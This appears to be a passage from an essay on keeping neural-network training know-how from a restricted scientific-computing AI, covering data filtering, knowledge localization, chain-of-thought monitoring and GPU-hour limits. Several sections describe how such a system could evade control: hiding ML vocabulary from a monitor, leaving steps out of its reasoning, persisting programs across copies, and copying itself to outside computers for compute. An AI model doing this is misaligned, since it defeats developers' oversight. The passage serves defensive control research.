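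The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues consider this amount of further training small in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The researchers think obtaining good text may be harder, since the set of questions and documents they drew on had cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering doesn't always work so well. Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Accuracy on the relevant questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Adding a second check by a much larger language model made the filter worse, although the larger model had been the best at sorting artificial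 test documents. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A filter for training software could easily have the same problem, because words like "gradient", "layer", "pipeline" and "checkpoint" all have other meanings in scientific computing.

**Filtering single tokens** avoids throwing out a whole document because of one paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. One version left these tokens in the input but did not train the models to predict them. The other also replaced them in the input with a placeholder.

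Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was less than a 7,000th of what the model trained with placeholders had used. When they removed whole documents instead, it was about a 30th. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They also did slightly worse in biology but not in other subjects, so most of the damage outside medicine was in a closely related subject. For training software, the closely related subjects are numerical methods and parallel computing, which a restricted system for scientific computing needs.

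**Knowledge localization** is a way to cope with documents that a classifier misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model learn the unwanted subject but confined it to a small set of parameters that they could delete afterwards. Their method treats three groups of documents differently:

- Documents that clearly belong to the unwanted subject update only the reserved parameters.
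- Documents that clearly don't belong to it go through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to do without them.
- All other documents update everything, as in ordinary training.

After training, the developers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes because the network tends to store what it learns from unlabelled text on the unwanted subject in the reserved parameters too. In a test, a model with 64 million parameters was meant to learn English but not retain Spanish, and 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from them as it would have from about one million tokens in ordinary training.

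In the more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning the subject took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after a standard unlearning method. The method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge. One training run also yields two models, a full one for trusted users and a restricted one. But the models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

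All these methods leave the model able to use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models answered well when shown the abstract with the question. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations when they relate to a forbidden subject, prevented this. But none of the defences held when the researchers both trained the models further and showed them the abstracts. Shilov and colleagues expect localization to have the same weakness.

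### From biology to training software

The experiments removed knowledge of medicine and biology, much of which consists of facts. Nobody can deduce from general principles which drug treats a particular infection, so a model trained on data without the answer can't supply it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for such precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents.

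A model can't deduce the best learning rate for a given network, or that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so filtering would probably remove such results about as well as it removes facts about biology. Parallel layouts are different, because a model could deduce them from documents that the developers want to keep. For example, the gradient is a sum over examples and MPI can add arrays across processes, and a filter can't stop a system from combining these two facts. Bengio and colleagues note that general AI systems may acquire skills that nobody trained them for by combining pieces of knowledge through reasoning.

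Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies text about medicine, while the ideal filter would identify text that makes a model better at medicine. For training software, the difference could be very large. A paper on particle sweeps doesn't mention neural networks, but it may well be more useful than a news article about AI for inventing a pipeline.

The tests also didn't measure whether a filtered model could work out what had been withheld from it. The 7,000-fold figure describes how well a model predicts medical text, and exam questions mostly test recall. Nobody gave the filtered models a difficult medical problem, a laboratory and a week to work on it. A restricted system might fail every question about sharded data parallelism and still come up with the method when its program ran out of memory.

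There is some evidence on the other side. Rathi and Radford kept biology in the training data, and parts of medicine follow from biology, yet the filtered models still scored close to chance on the medical exams. But models with 1.8 billion parameters can't reason at length, and two of the three small models that Zhao and colleagues tested rediscovered about half of 20 algorithms after unlearning. Rathi and Radford think filtering may become less effective again for very capable models, which may learn a subject from the few samples that slip through or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

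The main strength of filtering in these experiments, resistance to further training, is less relevant to training software. It protects against outsiders who obtain a model's parameters and try to teach it a forbidden subject, but anyone who can do that already has a working training framework. Withholding is supposed to stop people or systems that have access to the restricted system but not to ordinary AI software.

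A system trained on filtered data can still use knowledge supplied in its context, and this weakness is more serious here than it is for biology. A weapons programme needs many facts, but a training stack as small as picotron fits easily into a prompt. Even a filter that survives 300 million tokens of further training would be useless if a user pasted in the code. Developers who filter the training data therefore also have to control what the system can read while it works, including the software already installed on its machines.

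### Is a short distance a reason not to bother?

The arguments and replies below are inferences from the evidence on porting, reinvention and know-how, not a report of a debate among the researchers cited.

The simplest argument against withholding is that a capable system would soon work out the missing methods anyway. The derivations, the automatic planners and Baidu's experience with the ring all support this argument for the porting version. A developer would be mistaken to rely on a framework filter alone to prevent a skilled system from training a network on 64 GPUs.

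But a method that is easy to derive may still be hard to think of, like the majority vote algorithm that Zhao and colleagues' models missed. The porting evidence also applies only when somebody asks for a training program, so it is a poor guide to the from-scratch version.

The argument also sets the standard too high. People use locks that a burglar can open because opening them takes time and makes the burglary easier to notice. Withholding would be futile only if the delay was worthless, if attempts to get around it were no easier to notice, or if its drawbacks outweighed both benefits. The drawbacks are small for frameworks, but for collective operations they are so large that even a substantial delay might not justify them.

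### Delay and visibility

A system that remembers Megatron-LM can write a training program in one go, perhaps with little visible reasoning, while one that doesn't has to work out which processor needs which numbers, test its ideas and discard those that fail. Rathi and Radford similarly expect that an advanced model would have to reason at length about a filtered subject in its chain of thought, the text that many models write before they answer. This would give monitoring software much more to examine.

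The value of a delay depends on how often the system is checked. If software checks the system's reasoning every hour and can stop the system, a two-day delay allows dozens of chances to detect a problem. But if a person reads a sample of the logs once a month, even a two-week delay may achieve nothing.

Recognising an attempt is difficult too. A system that has never encountered the term "neural network" won't use it, and might instead write about fitting a parametrised function to observations with an adjoint gradient. A meteorologist would describe routine work in the same way. A monitor that searches for machine learning vocabulary would miss this. The monitor therefore has to understand machine learning better than the system it watches, so developers can't use a copy of the restricted system as the monitor.

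A model may also leave important steps out of its chain of thought, or a developer may hide the text from outside reviewers. In either case, the tests the system runs on a cluster would be better evidence, because the system can't find out whether a program works without running it.

The delay also happens only once, so a week's delay is worth much less than it would be if it recurred with every attempt. Once one copy of the system has worked out a layout, it can save the program for every other copy to use immediately. Developers can delete files between sessions, but a user may keep them. Another AI system could also supply the missing program, as Bengio and colleagues' concern about cooperation between systems with complementary skills implies.

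### Know-how, hardware and permission

Another objection to withholding is that it targets the wrong part of the work. Suppose a system needs 2 days to derive the layouts, 5 to implement them and 20 to tune the program on a cluster until it trains a good network. These numbers are invented, and a real project could differ considerably, but they show how the delay depends on what the developers withhold.

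| Situation | Deriving | Implementing | Tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 days | 5 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| Deriving and implementing take twice as long | 4 days | 10 days | 20 days | 34 days (+26%) |
| Tuning takes twice as long | 2 days | 5 days | 40 days | 47 days (+74%) |
| Deriving takes 60 days | 60 days | 5 days | 20 days | 85 days (+215%) |
| No access to a cluster | 2 days | 5 days | Impossible | Never finished |

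If removing the frameworks doubles the time spent deriving and implementing, it adds only a quarter to the total time. Removing know-how, such as published learning rates and batch-size formulas, could add far more because the system would have to find those values by experiment. Denying the system a cluster stops the work altogether, however quickly it reasons.

This objection fails if deriving the knowledge takes much longer than everything else, as in the fourth row. That could happen in the from-scratch version, and withholding knowledge of neural-network training would then be the most effective measure short of denying the cluster. The 60 days are as arbitrary as the other numbers and could be 6 or 600, since no experiment has measured them.

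How much a system needs know-how also depends on its hardware. A system with unlimited GPU time can replace a missing formula with a series of test runs, while one with little GPU time might use it all before finding a good learning rate. So filtering out know-how is most useful when combined with a limit on experiments. The results on biology also support this kind of filter more than any other.

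Restricting hardware has a weakness too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system skilled at cyberattacks could copy itself to many computers across the internet. It might also get its computing power there. A limit on GPU time therefore depends on the security around the system, which may be one reason to put hacking ahead of training software when deciding what to withhold.

A restricted system for scientific computing needs a cluster for its legitimate work, and a cluster that can run a fluid solver can train a network. Taking the cluster away would protect against misuse, but it would also make the system useless. A more practical rule is to let the system run small jobs freely and have someone review the large ones. At six operations per parameter per token, training the running example on 193 billion tokens takes about 7,800 GPU-hours, or five days on 64 GPUs, if every GPU sustains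 400 trillion operations per second. A limit of 500 GPU-hours without review would allow plenty of solver testing but not a full training run of this size.

The limit would have to apply to the total across all jobs, because a program can save a checkpoint at the end of one job and continue in the next. It also wouldn't prevent the system from training much smaller networks, since training with fewer parameters and tokens takes less computation. A long climate simulation may need as many GPU-hours as the training run, so the reviewer would still have to read the code to find out which it was.
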